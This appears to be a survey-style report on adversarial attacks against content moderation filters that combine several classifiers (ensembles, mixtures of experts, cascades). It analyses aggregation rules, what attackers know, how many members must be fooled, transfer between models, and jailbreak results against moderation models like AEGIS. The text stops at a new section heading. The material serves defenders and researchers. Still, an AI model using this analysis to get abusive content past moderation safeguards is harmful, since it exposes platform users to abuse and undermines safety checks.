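# Adversarial attacks on ensemble and mixture-of-experts content moderation classifiers

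## What does it mean to attack the members of a moderation ensemble?

Content moderation classifiers estimate whether a comment, an image or a chatbot's reply breaks a platform's rules. Many moderation filters run several classifiers on the same item and combine their outputs into one decision to allow or block it. An adversarial attack on such a filter is a deliberate change to the item that makes the filter decide wrongly. An attacker can treat the filter as a closed box and target its final decision, or can target the classifiers inside it. The individual classifiers usually reveal more information than the final decision does, and an attacker may have an exact or near copy of one of them. Much of the controlled evidence on such attacks comes from image classifiers, which limits what it can show about attacks on comment moderation.

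### One classifier, one threshold

A moderation classifier is a function *s* that takes a piece of content *x* and returns a score *s(x)*, usually between 0 and 1. The filter compares the score with a threshold *t* and flags the content when *s(x) ≥ t*. Language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe" fit the same description. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take the model's logits for the two answers (the raw numbers *z* that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities) and convert them into a score:

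p_unsafe(x) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

A lower threshold means stricter enforcement. FlexGuard returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and its developers suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose regimes. On a scale from 0 to 1, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, and 0.5 for another classifier, which is built on the language model RoBERTa. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) treats 0.5 as the common default for commercial services that return continuous scores. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) interprets these scores as the perceived likelihood that language is offensive or harmful, and warns against taking them as ground truth. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks comments scoring 0.55 and 0.95 alike, but the first is much closer to the threshold,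 so an attacker needs far less work to get it through.

An attack can make violating content pass as allowed, which is called evasion, or cause harmless content to be blocked, which is called false flagging. Researchers sometimes use "evasion" for both, but the harms differ, since the first lets abuse through and the second silences someone. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumption* (2020) attacked classifiers of hateful memes both ways, making hateful memes appear harmless and harmless ones appear hateful. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs that get the wrong decision the attacker wants. Defenders more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack, but high robust accuracy under a weak attack is little evidence that the system would withstand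 a stronger one.

### Ensembles, mixtures of experts and cascades

An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one decision using a fixed aggregation rule. Suppose a forum's comment filter is an ensemble of three members, all trained to detect abuse. The word model scores a comment by the words it contains. The character model reads letter by letter, which helps it with misspellings. The transformer, a larger neural network, reads each word in the context of the words around it. All three members score every comment, and the aggregation rule is a majority vote.

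A mixture of experts uses an additional trainable component, instead of a fixed rule, to predict from each input how much each member should contribute (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*). This component is called the router, or gate, and the members are called experts. In the forum's filter, a router might send oddly spelled comments to the character model and all other comments to the transformer.

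Pavlitska and her co-authors distinguish two kinds of mixture-of-experts. In a model-level mixture, each expert is a whole network, trained beforehand, that can classify on its own. In a layer-level mixture, the experts are parts of a single network, such as one layer among many, and their outputs are internal numbers that can't be read as verdicts on a comment. Layer-level mixtures are common in language processing, while model-level ones have mostly been used in computer vision. A moderation filter that runs on a "mixture-of-experts" language model may therefore contain no separate classifiers. In that case, its experts have no thresholds or votes, and an attack on one of them is an attack on part of a single classifier.

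A cascade runs its stages in sequence and passes on only some of the content. The forum could have the word model score every comment and run the transformer only when that score is near the threshold. The last stage may be a person. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, describes set-ups in which a human sees only the content close to the threshold. A system can be both an ensemble and a cascade. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes a commercial phishing-page detector in which several models examined different aspects of a page's image and security analysts received the uncertain cases. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such cases. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using optimisation.

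### The main aggregation rules

Let the members' scores be s₁ to sₙ, and let each member's vote vᵢ be 1 if sᵢ ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Suppose an abusive comment is written in a dialect that was rare in the transformer's training data. The word model scores it 0.80, the character model 0.62 and the transformer 0.05, and every threshold is 0.5. Whether the forum blocks the comment depends on the rule for combining the members' scores or votes.

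| Rule | Blocks when | Result for the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then threshold | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n ≥ t | average 0.49: allowed |
| Majority vote | v₁ + … + vₙ > n/2 | two votes of three: blocked |
| Block-if-any | at least one vᵢ = 1 | blocked |
| Weighted vote, with weights that sum to 1 | w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ 1/2 | with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 the sum is 0.4: allowed |
| Top-k routing | the average score of the k experts with the largest router weights, weighted by those weights, is ≥ t | with k = 1 and the transformer chosen, 0.05: allowed |

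Each rule has variants. *ATHENA* (2020), a defence for image classifiers, implements averaging of probabilities, averaging of logits, a majority vote, a vote among each member's two most likely classes, and random selection of one member. When logits are averaged, one very confident member can outweigh the rest, because logits, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, observed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Many of their attacked images fooled only one of three members, but that member's logits moved the sum enough to produce the wrong class.

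Block-if-any logic also appears inside single services that score several kinds of harm. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model (Typica.ai)* (2025), a vendor's own comparison, counted a text as toxic if one commercial moderation service returned true for any harm category. This was the benchmark's rule, and the service's customers may use a different one.

### What counts as a small change

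An adversarial example is an altered input that gets the wrong label although, to a human, it is still the same thing. For images researchers can write this down neatly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the distance between the original *x* and the altered *x′* be small and that the classifier's label for *x′* differ from the true label of *x*. A frequent choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, with a bound ε:

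x′ = x + δ, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

A typical bound ε on the change to each pixel value is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The attacker uses the gradient to search within that bound for the change that increases the classifier's error most. The gradient lists how fast the error rises as each pixel value rises. The simplest method moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the error. Stronger methods take many small steps and bring the image back within the bound after each one.

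Text allows no such steps. Between one word and the next there is nothing, and a single changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define a textual adversarial example as one that gets a wrong label while its similarity to the original stays above a minimum. They then found that they needed four limits to make attacks comparable:

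- a similarity of at least 0.84, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors;
- at most 50 candidate replacements for each word;
- at most 30% of the words changed in news items, which averaged 44 words, and 10% in film reviews, which averaged 208;
- at most 50 queries to the classifier for each word of the text.

In an average news item this permits about 13 changed words, which a reader would often notice. The limits also don't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. The candidates come from lists of words with similar vectors, and Li and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees they are all synonyms. The similarity score comes from a neural network and can be wrong. Counting edits can also rule out changes that preserve meaning. In an example from NIST's report, a forbidden term drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters shares almost nothing with the plain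 word, yet a person reads the same term in both, and a chatbot that refused the plain word answered the drawing. Edit limits suit moderation even less well, since a person who wants to post abuse need not stay close to any original wording as long as the target understands. Success rates from text experiments with strict limits on edits may therefore understate what a real abuser could do, while those from experiments with loose limits may include texts that no longer mean what the original did.

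### Why a vote has no gradient

A vote changes only when some member's score crosses its threshold. In the forum's filter, an edit that lowers the character model's score from 0.62 to 0.56 moves it halfway to the threshold of 0.5, but the tally stays at two votes to one and the comment stays blocked. An attacker has to see the character model's score, not just the vote, to detect this progress and know how much further the score must fall.

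The vote vᵢ is a step function of the score sᵢ, with a slope of zero everywhere except at sᵢ = t, where the slope is undefined. By the chain rule, this slope multiplies each member's contribution to the gradient of the final decision with respect to the input, so that gradient is zero almost everywhere, however steep the members' scores are. The literature often loosely calls such a function non-differentiable, meaning that it has no useful gradient because it jumps or stays constant as the input changes slightly. An averaging filter's final decision is also a step, but it depends only on the average score, which changes smoothly, whereas a voting filter reduces each score to yes or no before combining them. Top-k routing adds another jump, because a slight change to the input can alter which expert the router picks.

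The members still have gradients. An attacker who can access them can optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the members' scores that stands in for the decision. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) used a similar method to attack its own image classifier, which thresholds its networks' outputs to produce a string of bits. The experimenters replaced the final step with a small neural network so that gradients could pass through.

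A vote can thus look more robust than it is. Gradient masking is apparent robustness that exists only because the attack received no useful gradient, and Athalye and colleagues list non-differentiable steps among its causes. Li and colleagues tested SAFER, a defence that runs one classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text, against a standard word-substitution attack that reads scores. On a news-topic benchmark, replacing averaged logits with a vote among the copies raised accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 78.6% and cut the attack success rate from 66.1% to 17.6%. The copies differed so little that they nearly always agreed, so the vote shares sat close to 0 or 1 and the attack had no changes in score to guide it. Li and colleagues therefore do not credit the vote with deeper robustness. Results for a related defence that hides random words fit this explanation. Voting raised its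 accuracy under attack from 21.5% to 68.6% when it hid 5% of the words, but only from 37.9% to 47.9% when it hid 90%, presumably because the copies then disagreed more and the vote shares still moved.

An attacker with full access to the members of an image-classification ensemble can eliminate the protection that voting provides. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a majority vote of three networks to 1.5% by following the gradient of the networks' averaged probabilities. Their attack was adaptive, meaning that it was designed with knowledge of the defence, whereas the word-substitution attack on SAFER was not adapted to voting.

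A drawback of attacking a smooth average is that it doesn't show which member is close to being fooled. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that, for linear classifiers, an attack that fools their weighted combination need not fool each of them. The dialect comment's average, for example, is already below 0.5, so an attacker who lowers only the average would stop at once, even though two members still block the comment under a block-if-any rule.

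### What the attacker may know

NIST sorts attacks by knowledge into white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, and gray-box for the range between. For an ensemble these labels are too coarse, because its secrets come apart:

- **Member weights.** The attacker holds the trained parameters of the members (not to be confused with the weights in a vote) and can compute every member's gradient offline.
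- **Member scores.** The attacker submits content and sees s₁ to sₙ, which is enough to estimate by trial which edits help.
- **The aggregation rule.** The attacker knows how the filter combines the scores, with its thresholds and voting weights.
- **Only the final decision.** The attacker learns "allowed" or "blocked" and no scores, which is decision-only access.

An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Someone can download an open toxicity classifier, and so know all its parameters, without knowing whether the forum uses it. In the running example, an attacker who knows that the majority decides but sees no scores can infer from a block that at least two members objected, but not which ones. An attacker who sees scores of 0.80, 0.62 and 0.05 next to a block, and guesses that every threshold is 0.5, can rule out the plain average, which is 0.49, but cannot tell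 whether one vote would have been enough.

The developers of a forum that buys a moderation service receive its scores and decide how to use them, while a person posting a comment usually sees only whether it appears. The models behind the best-known services are not public, as *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* notes, so even paying customers don't have the parameters. An attacker without the parameters can build a substitute model and hope that inputs made to fool it also fool the hidden target, which is called transfer. The hateful-meme study gave some of its attackers the target's training data but not the target, and reported that examples made on a model trained on that data were strong attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which studies image classifiers, argues that an example that fools several substitutes at once is more likely to fool an unseen model.

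Without a good substitute model, the attacker has to send queries to the filter itself. An attacker can query a laboratory classifier any number of times, but a platform may respond to a flagged query (a submission that the filter blocks) with a warning, a closer look at the account or a ban.

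## How do moderation systems combine several classifiers?

Published moderation systems combine classifiers for two main reasons: different models make different mistakes, and the most accurate models cost too much to run on everything. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared open language models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks and found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. A system that blocked anything either model flagged would still block at least 85% of the harmless items, because Llama alone flags that many. Systems therefore need a way to decide which classifier to trust on each item. Research prototypes mostly do this by comparing the classifiers' skills, while several production systems order the classifiers by cost.

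### AEGIS: a random draw weighted by past performance

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter for chatbot conversations that learns over time how much weight to give each of its three models. The filter is a research framework from Nvidia and was tested in simulation. All three are language models trained further on 11,000 human-labelled conversations. Two started from Llama Guard, an existing moderation model, and differ in whether they treat items that annotators marked "Needs Caution" as safe or unsafe. The third started from a general-purpose model with 43 billion parameters. The paper calls all three models experts, but their weights depend on their past records, whereas a mixture of experts sets weights according to the item being classified.

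Every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each new item, AEGIS then goes through four steps:

1. It collects a verdict from each of the K experts, 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe.
2. It draws one expert at random, with probability pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + w_K), and adopts that expert's verdict.
3. It receives the right answer from a human reviewer or a judging model, and computes each expert's loss lᵢ.
4. It replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢ · exp(−η lᵢ), where the learning rate η sets how hard a mistake hits.

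Suppose the forum's filter used this scheme with η = 0.05, a value from the AEGIS experiments, and a loss of 1 for each mistake. After 40 mistakes by the word model, 20 by the character model and none by the transformer, the weights are 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The filter then follows the transformer on about 67% of comments, the character model on 24% and the word model on 9%.

The theory behind the scheme measures success by regret, the gap between the losses the filter actually suffered and those of the best single expert, chosen with hindsight:

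R_T = E[ Σₜ lₜ(Iₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ lₜ(i) ]

Here Iₜ is the expert drawn in round t, and both sums run over T rounds. With a suitable learning rate, regret grows no faster than O(√(T log K)), even on the worst possible sequence of items. Regret per item therefore shrinks like √(log K / T). If we ignore the constant factor, this is about 0.033 for three experts after 1,000 items and 0.003 after 100,000.

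This guarantee is only relative to the best expert. An attack that fools all three experts adds nothing to the regret, because the best expert suffers the same loss. The guarantee also depends on feedback, which is expensive, so Ghosh and colleagues propose running the scheme in phases. The filter adapts for a short stretch, then picks the best expert to moderate alone for a much longer stretch before adapting again, so a single classifier would handle most of AEGIS's traffic.

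In the simulation, AEGIS received prompts one at a time from a public moderation dataset, with GPT-4 providing feedback, and came to favour the best expert. The plain scheme is slow to switch when a trusted expert starts to fail, so Ghosh and colleagues also tried a perturbed version. The formula in the paper adds the same constant to every weight at each update, which stops any weight from falling to zero, so weaker experts can still be chosen. They suggest that this also hinders attackers, who can't tell which expert answered, but they did not test this and left attacks on the whole ensemble to future work.

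They did attack some of the underlying models individually. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded 67% of the time against the original Llama Guard and 33% after further training. For the 43-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 89% to 0%. These percentages are rough because the search supplied only 30 prompts. In most of the successful attacks, the model repeated a word, produced nonsense or returned nothing, rather than classifying the content as safe. An ensemble of language models therefore needs a rule for members that return no verdict.

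### MoMoE: routing by community or by norm

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built *MoMoE*, a research prototype that reweights its experts for every comment. A fixed ranking of experts makes little sense on Reddit, because one forum may welcome a joke that another would remove. The researchers tested the prototype on comments posted in 2016 and 2017, treating moderators' decisions to remove or keep each comment as the correct answers.

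In the first step, "allocate", a router gives each expert a weight. Goyal and colleagues tried two ways of computing it. In the first, they trained a small language model to predict which community, or which kind of rule violation, a comment most resembles. It predicted the community correctly 78% of the time and the kind of violation 62% of the time. In the second, they turned comments into vectors and measured the new comment's average similarity to each expert's comments. A softmax converts these similarities into weights that sum to 1. An expert whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's, on a scale from −1 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the weight.

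In the second step, "predict", one of two alternative teams of experts votes to remove or keep the comment. The first team has seven community experts, each a language model fine-tuned on one forum, such as r/science or r/AskHistorians. The second has five norm-violation experts, each trained on one theme, such as incivility or spam, across all seven forums.

The third step, "aggregate", keeps the K experts with the largest weights and combines their votes in one of two ways:

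- **Weighted dot product.** The filter adds up the weights of the experts that voted for removal and removes the comment if the sum exceeds 0.5.
- **Majority vote.** The K experts' votes count equally, whatever their weights.

With K = 3 and weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, if only the first expert votes for removal, the dot product is 0.60 and the comment is removed, while the majority vote keeps it up. The votes are step functions under both strategies, but the weights in the dot product vary smoothly with the comment. This gives an attacker a gradient of the router, which shows how to shift weight between experts but not how to change any expert's vote. Under the majority vote, the weights matter only when they change which K experts take part.

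On 30 communities that had supplied no training data, the best community team reached a micro-F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.72, and the best norm-violation team reached 0.67. The community team's results varied more from forum to forum than the norm team's. On the seven forums that the experts came from, combining them usually lowered accuracy slightly. With experts built on the Mistral model, the community team scored 0.867 on r/changemyview, against 0.918 for that forum's own expert alone, though on r/politics the team scored slightly higher, at 0.783 against 0.781. The prototype is useful because it covers communities with no moderation history of their own. In a fourth step, GPT-4o explains to human moderators which experts drove a decision. Anyone who could read those explanations would learn much more about the system than an ordinary poster does.

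### JurEE: specialists under a maximum

The members of an ensemble can also each cover a different type of harm. *JurEE Not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a filter for a bank's chatbot, built on small encoders (language models that classify text rather than generate it). One output recognises ordinary banking questions, and five others each estimate the probability of one problem: harmful content, an attack on the system, an off-topic request, a vulnerable customer or a complaint. The training data include real chatbot conversations from an Australian bank, but the results come from offline tests, so this report treats JurEE as a prototype.

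Its unsafe score is the largest of the five problem scores:

s_unsafe(x) = max(s₁(x), …, s₅(x))

Blocking a post when the maximum of the five scores reaches a single threshold *t* is equivalent to the block-if-any rule with that threshold for every classifier, because the maximum reaches *t* exactly when at least one score does. Unlike a count of yes-or-no flags, the maximum has a useful gradient, which is the gradient of whichever score is currently highest.

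JurEE's specialised outputs are also less independent than the word "ensemble" implies. In the main version, they share one embedding layer, which first turns words into vectors. Nasrabadi also built six separate small models, which reached an F1 of 0.89, against 0.88 for a single model of the same size, but took 89 seconds to process the test set instead of under 3. The specialised outputs don't cross-check one another either. An insult sent to the chatbot may raise only the harmful-content score, so an attacker can evade the filter by lowering that score below the threshold, unless another score rises above it.

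### Production cascades

Running three or seven large models on every message is feasible in an experiment, but operators with millions of messages a day tend to build cascades, which start with the filter that needs the least computation. The US food-delivery company DoorDash runs a cascade called SafeChat on messages between customers and couriers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an account by one of the company's engineers, describes two versions of the system.

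DoorDash's moderation system originally had three stages. First, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, with its threshold set so low that it passed only clearly harmless text. A fast language model checked the rest and left 0.2% for a slower, more precise model, which scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If a customer's message scored 4 or more in at least two of these categories, the courier could cancel the order. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, enough to train its own model, which replaced the first two stages. According to Pereira, this model now handles 99.8% of messages alone.

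In *SafeChat*, a conference talk with the same short title that InfoQ posted in August 2026, Pereira gives a looser figure of "less than 10%" for the share of messages that go on to the language model. At the 4 million messages a day that she reports, 0.2% would be 8,000 calls to the language model and 10% would be 400,000. The two figures are compatible, since 10% is only an upper limit, but they imply very different costs. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per message, the costly stage c₂, and a share p of messages goes on to the costly stage, the average cost per message is c₁ + p·c₂. If the costly stage costs 100 times as much as the cheap one, escalating 0.2% of messages adds a fifth to the cost of the cheap stage alone, while escalating 10% makes the total eleven times as high.

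The saving changes the logic of the decision. A two-stage cascade of this kind blocks a message only when

s₁(x) ≥ t₁ and s₂(x) ≥ t₂

which is the reverse of block-if-any, because every stage has to object. The cascade can't catch a larger share of violating messages than its first stage passes on. If the cheap filter picks out 95% of abusive messages and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and a better language model can never raise that above 95%.

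DoorDash ran into this limit when its internal model cleared some abusive messages as safe, so the language model never received them. The language model might have recognized the abbreviations they used. The team learned of the problem through complaints that reached its safety staff, and retrained the internal model. Pereira notes that nobody can look at every message that gets through at this volume.

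People who use the chat can't see SafeChat's scores, only its actions. The filter censors a swear word, blocks an insult, and for a threat also offers the other party a free cancellation. An attacker who controlled both accounts would therefore learn roughly how severe the filter judged a message to be, which is more than a block alone would reveal. DoorDash has since turned the design into a general platform where other teams choose models and set the conditions between stages through a web interface. Because they can do this without writing code, a published description of such a filter can quickly become outdated.

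### TikTok and OpenAI

TikTok faces the same cost problem with video. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that TikTok runs in production. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk "seed" videos and passes on only those that resemble one, which keeps 97.5% of the traffic from reaching the second stage. The second stage is a language model that also takes in images. It answers yes or no to a question about whether the video violates a policy, and the system turns that answer into a score as FlexGuard does.

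The company reports that the cascade costs 1.5% of what running the large model on everything would. That is less than the 2.5% of videos that reach the large model, so the two figures presumably use different baselines. In a live comparison covering 12 kinds of violation, the system raised the number of moderation actions by 41% and precision, the share of flagged videos that really break the rules, by 19%. The offline tests don't measure how many violations the first stage misses, because Wang and colleagues drew their test videos from those it had passed on to the large model. They acknowledge that a cascade can miss violations this way.

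The TikTok team also compared ways of merging two probabilities, one for a specific violation and one for whether to act at all. Both come from the same model rather than from separate ensemble members, but the merging rules are familiar: a maximum, a weighted sum, a union of probabilities and a Bayesian combination. They scored between 68.67 and 68.83 on the main accuracy measure, compared with 68.73 without merging. TikTok therefore had almost no reason to prefer one rule based on accuracy on ordinary content, and the team did not compare the rules under attack. The paper describes the architecture but does not give thresholds.

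OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar cascade in production. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner checks it against a written policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI does not publish the cascade's thresholds or the rule that turns several results into one action. It did release gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that works on the same principle as Safety Reasoner, so an attacker can download and study a model similar to the hidden second stage.

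### What operators disclose about aggregation

The clearest descriptions of how classifiers are combined come from cloud companies, whose customers have to write software that handles the filter's output. Microsoft calls the filter on its Azure OpenAI service an "ensemble of classification models". Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each of which sorts text into four levels of severity, and optional yes-or-no classifiers for jailbreak attempts and copied material. If content exceeds the severity threshold in any one category, Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. The default threshold for the four main categories is "medium".

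Google Cloud's Model Armor reports an overall match if at least one of its filters matches, according to the reference page *SanitizationResult*. The response also lists each filter's result.

Developers who use these services can therefore see much of the individual classifiers' output. On Azure this includes the category, the severity level and whether the filter blocked the content, and Microsoft offers these annotations even for categories in which the developer has turned blocking off. Developers can hide this information from their own users, but any user can open a developer account, so hiding it gives little protection.

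A failure or delay can change which classifiers check an item without the user knowing. According to Azure's documentation, if its filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the developer gets an error message. If DoorDash's internal model fails, the system switches to an outside vendor's classifier.

Microsoft and Google publish the rule for combining their classifiers, but not the classifiers themselves. The three prototypes' developers describe both and announced plans to release the models.

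The table below groups the systems by combination rule. The last column matters to an attacker who has the member classifiers' parameters or a good substitute for them. For text, the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the words, and must then turn it into a change of wording.

| Aggregation rule | System | Status | Useful gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw by weight, then one fixed expert | AEGIS | Prototype | Yes, where the experts give scores: the draw does not depend on the item |
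| Top-K, weighted dot product | MoMoE | Prototype | Partly: through the router's weights, not the votes |
| Top-K, majority vote | MoMoE | Prototype | No |
| Maximum of scores | JurEE | Prototype | Yes, from the highest score |
| Block-if-any | Azure OpenAI filter | Production | No: the combined result is a yes or no |
| Block-if-any | Google Model Armor | Production | No: the combined result is a yes or no |
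| Cascade | SafeChat | Production | In the internal model's score, but not across the cut-off between stages |
| Cascade | TikTok's video filter | Production | Within each stage, but not across the cut-off |
| Cascade, final rule unpublished | OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Production | Unknown |

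## How many classifiers must an attacker fool?

The number of classifiers an attacker must fool depends on the aggregation rule and on whether the attacker wants evasion or false flagging. Suppose a filter has n members and blocks an item when at least q of them flag it. If all n members correctly flag an abusive comment, the attacker must fool at least n − q + 1 of them to get it through, which leaves at most q − 1 flags. If no member flags a harmless comment, the attacker must fool at least q of them to get it blocked.

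| Rule | Flags needed to block (q) | Members to fool for evasion | Members to fool for false flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-if-any | 1 | all n | 1 |
| Majority vote, n odd | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |
| Block only on unanimity | n | 1 | all n |

The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each time an operator lowers q by one, evasion requires fooling one more member and false flagging requires fooling one fewer. A two-stage cascade such as DoorDash's belongs in the unanimity row because an attacker must fool only one stage to evade it but both stages to cause a false flag.

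When an ensemble averages its members' scores, the number of classifiers an attacker must fool is not fixed. If three members each score a comment 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who lowers one member's score to 0.05 brings the average to 0.48, and the comment passes.

The counts in the table also assume that every member classifies the content correctly before the attack. The forum's transformer already misses the dialect comment, so the attacker has to fool only the other two members under block-if-any, and only one of them under a majority vote. Specialised members, such as those of JurEE or the Azure OpenAI filter, lower the count further. If only one member covers a given kind of harm, the attacker has to fool only one classifier to evade the filter, even under block-if-any, and only one to cause a false flag.

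### What extra members are worth

Suppose the forum's three members would all catch a certain kind of abuse, and an attack fools each of them with probability 0.3. If they fail independently, the chance of evasion under each rule is:

- block-if-any: 0.3³ = 2.7%
- majority vote: 3 · 0.3² · 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%
- block only on unanimity: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

If the members always fail together, the rule makes no difference and all three figures are 30%. Real ensembles probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose that once an attack has fooled one member, it fools each further member 70% of the time. Evasion under block-if-any then succeeds 0.3 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 14.7% of the time, more than five times the 2.7% for independent members.

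| How the members fail | Block-if-any | Majority vote | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| Each further member falls 70% of the time | 14.7% | 33.6% | 41.7% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The majority and unanimity figures in the middle row assume that the members are interchangeable, so every pair is equally likely to fail together. Under this assumption, a majority vote is slightly easier to evade than a single member because any of the three pairs can fail together. For false flagging at the same rates, the block-if-any and unanimity columns swap values. Dependence between members then helps a block-if-any filter by lowering the attacker's success rate from 65.7% towards 30%.

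For two members, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If an attack fools the members with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two failures, it fools both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two members are each fooled with probability 0.3, and the second is fooled 70% of the time when the first is, their correlation is ρ ≈ 0.57. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) uses a measure that also works for larger ensembles, dividing the share of inputs that fool all members by the product of the members' individual rates. Independent failures give a ratio of 1. In the three-member example above, the ratio is 5.4 if each further member is fooled 70% of the time once the earlier ones are, and 11.1 if all three are always fooled together.

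Both measures require testing the members on the same input, which is easy to get wrong. A comment disguised to fool the word model might be quite different from one disguised to fool the transformer, but a single comment has to get past both models in the forum's filter. Success rates from separate attacks show that each member has a weakness, but not how often one comment exploits both.

### Why one input fools several members

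Classifiers' errors are not independent because an attack that fools one can also fool another. This transfer is more likely between classifiers that were trained on similar data, started from the same base model or rely on the same features.

Adam and Speciel explain this geometrically for image classifiers. If a classifier behaves almost linearly near an image, a small change lowers its confidence in the right answer whenever the change points against its gradient, which is true of half of all directions. For two classifiers whose gradients lie at an angle θ to each other, the share of directions that lower both is

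(π − θ) / 2π

The share of directions that push two classifiers toward error at once is one half when their gradients coincide, a quarter when they are at right angles and zero when they are exactly opposed. Three independently trained classifiers tend to have gradients at roughly right angles, so about an eighth of all directions work against all three. An attacker who can compute the gradients can find one of these directions without guessing. Under the same linear approximation, if the three are equally hard to fool and their gradients are at right angles, an attacker can fool them all by moving √3 ≈ 1.7 times as far as for one, which makes the attack more conspicuous.

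Adam and Speciel trained ensembles of three networks on handwritten digits and small images of clothing, some with a penalty that pushed the networks' gradients apart. Ensembles with a smaller share of common directions tended to be harder to fool. But a strong iterative attack with a larger permitted change had a high success rate whether or not the networks had trained with the penalty.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) ran a larger experiment to examine which shared features matter most. They trained 60 classifiers to tell manipulated face images from real ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 manipulated images to fool each detector in turn, changing no pixel value by more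 than 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59. They used a version of AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and CW-EOT, which seeks changes that still work after the image has been slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise.

The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rises when two detectors share a property, with the other measured properties held fixed.

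| Property shared by both detectors | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training images | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad family of design (convolutional or transformer) | +3.7 | +7.1 |

All eight increases were statistically significant. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors of the same design respond similarly to small changes, and that detectors with the same training history learn the same unreliable cues. They did not examine the networks' gradients or internal representations to check this.

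Transfer averaged 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT, well below the 70% in the worked example. An attacker with many substitute models does much better. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one of the altered versions of an image fooled the target 64.5% of the time on average. They left out substitutes that had the target's exact design or were trained on all its manipulated images. The 64.5% figure is an upper bound, since an attacker needs some feedback from the target to find out which version works.

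Evidence for text is thinner. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) built four toxicity classifiers from two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained one copy of each model on human-written comments and another on machine-written statements about minority groups, then attacked all four with word substitutions computed from the classifiers' gradients. Next they switched off each classifier's 144 attention heads, the small units that determine how much each word draws on the others, one at a time. The head whose removal best restored accuracy on the attacked texts was the same in both BERT classifiers. The two RoBERTa classifiers also shared such a head, though a different one from BERT's. Two ensemble members built on the same base model can thus have the same weak spot despite different training data. This doesn't prove that one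 altered comment would fool both, but attacks do transfer between text moderators. In *EvoHarmBench* (2026), rewrites tuned against one moderator kept 66–73% of their success rate on others.

### Three detectors joined by block-if-any

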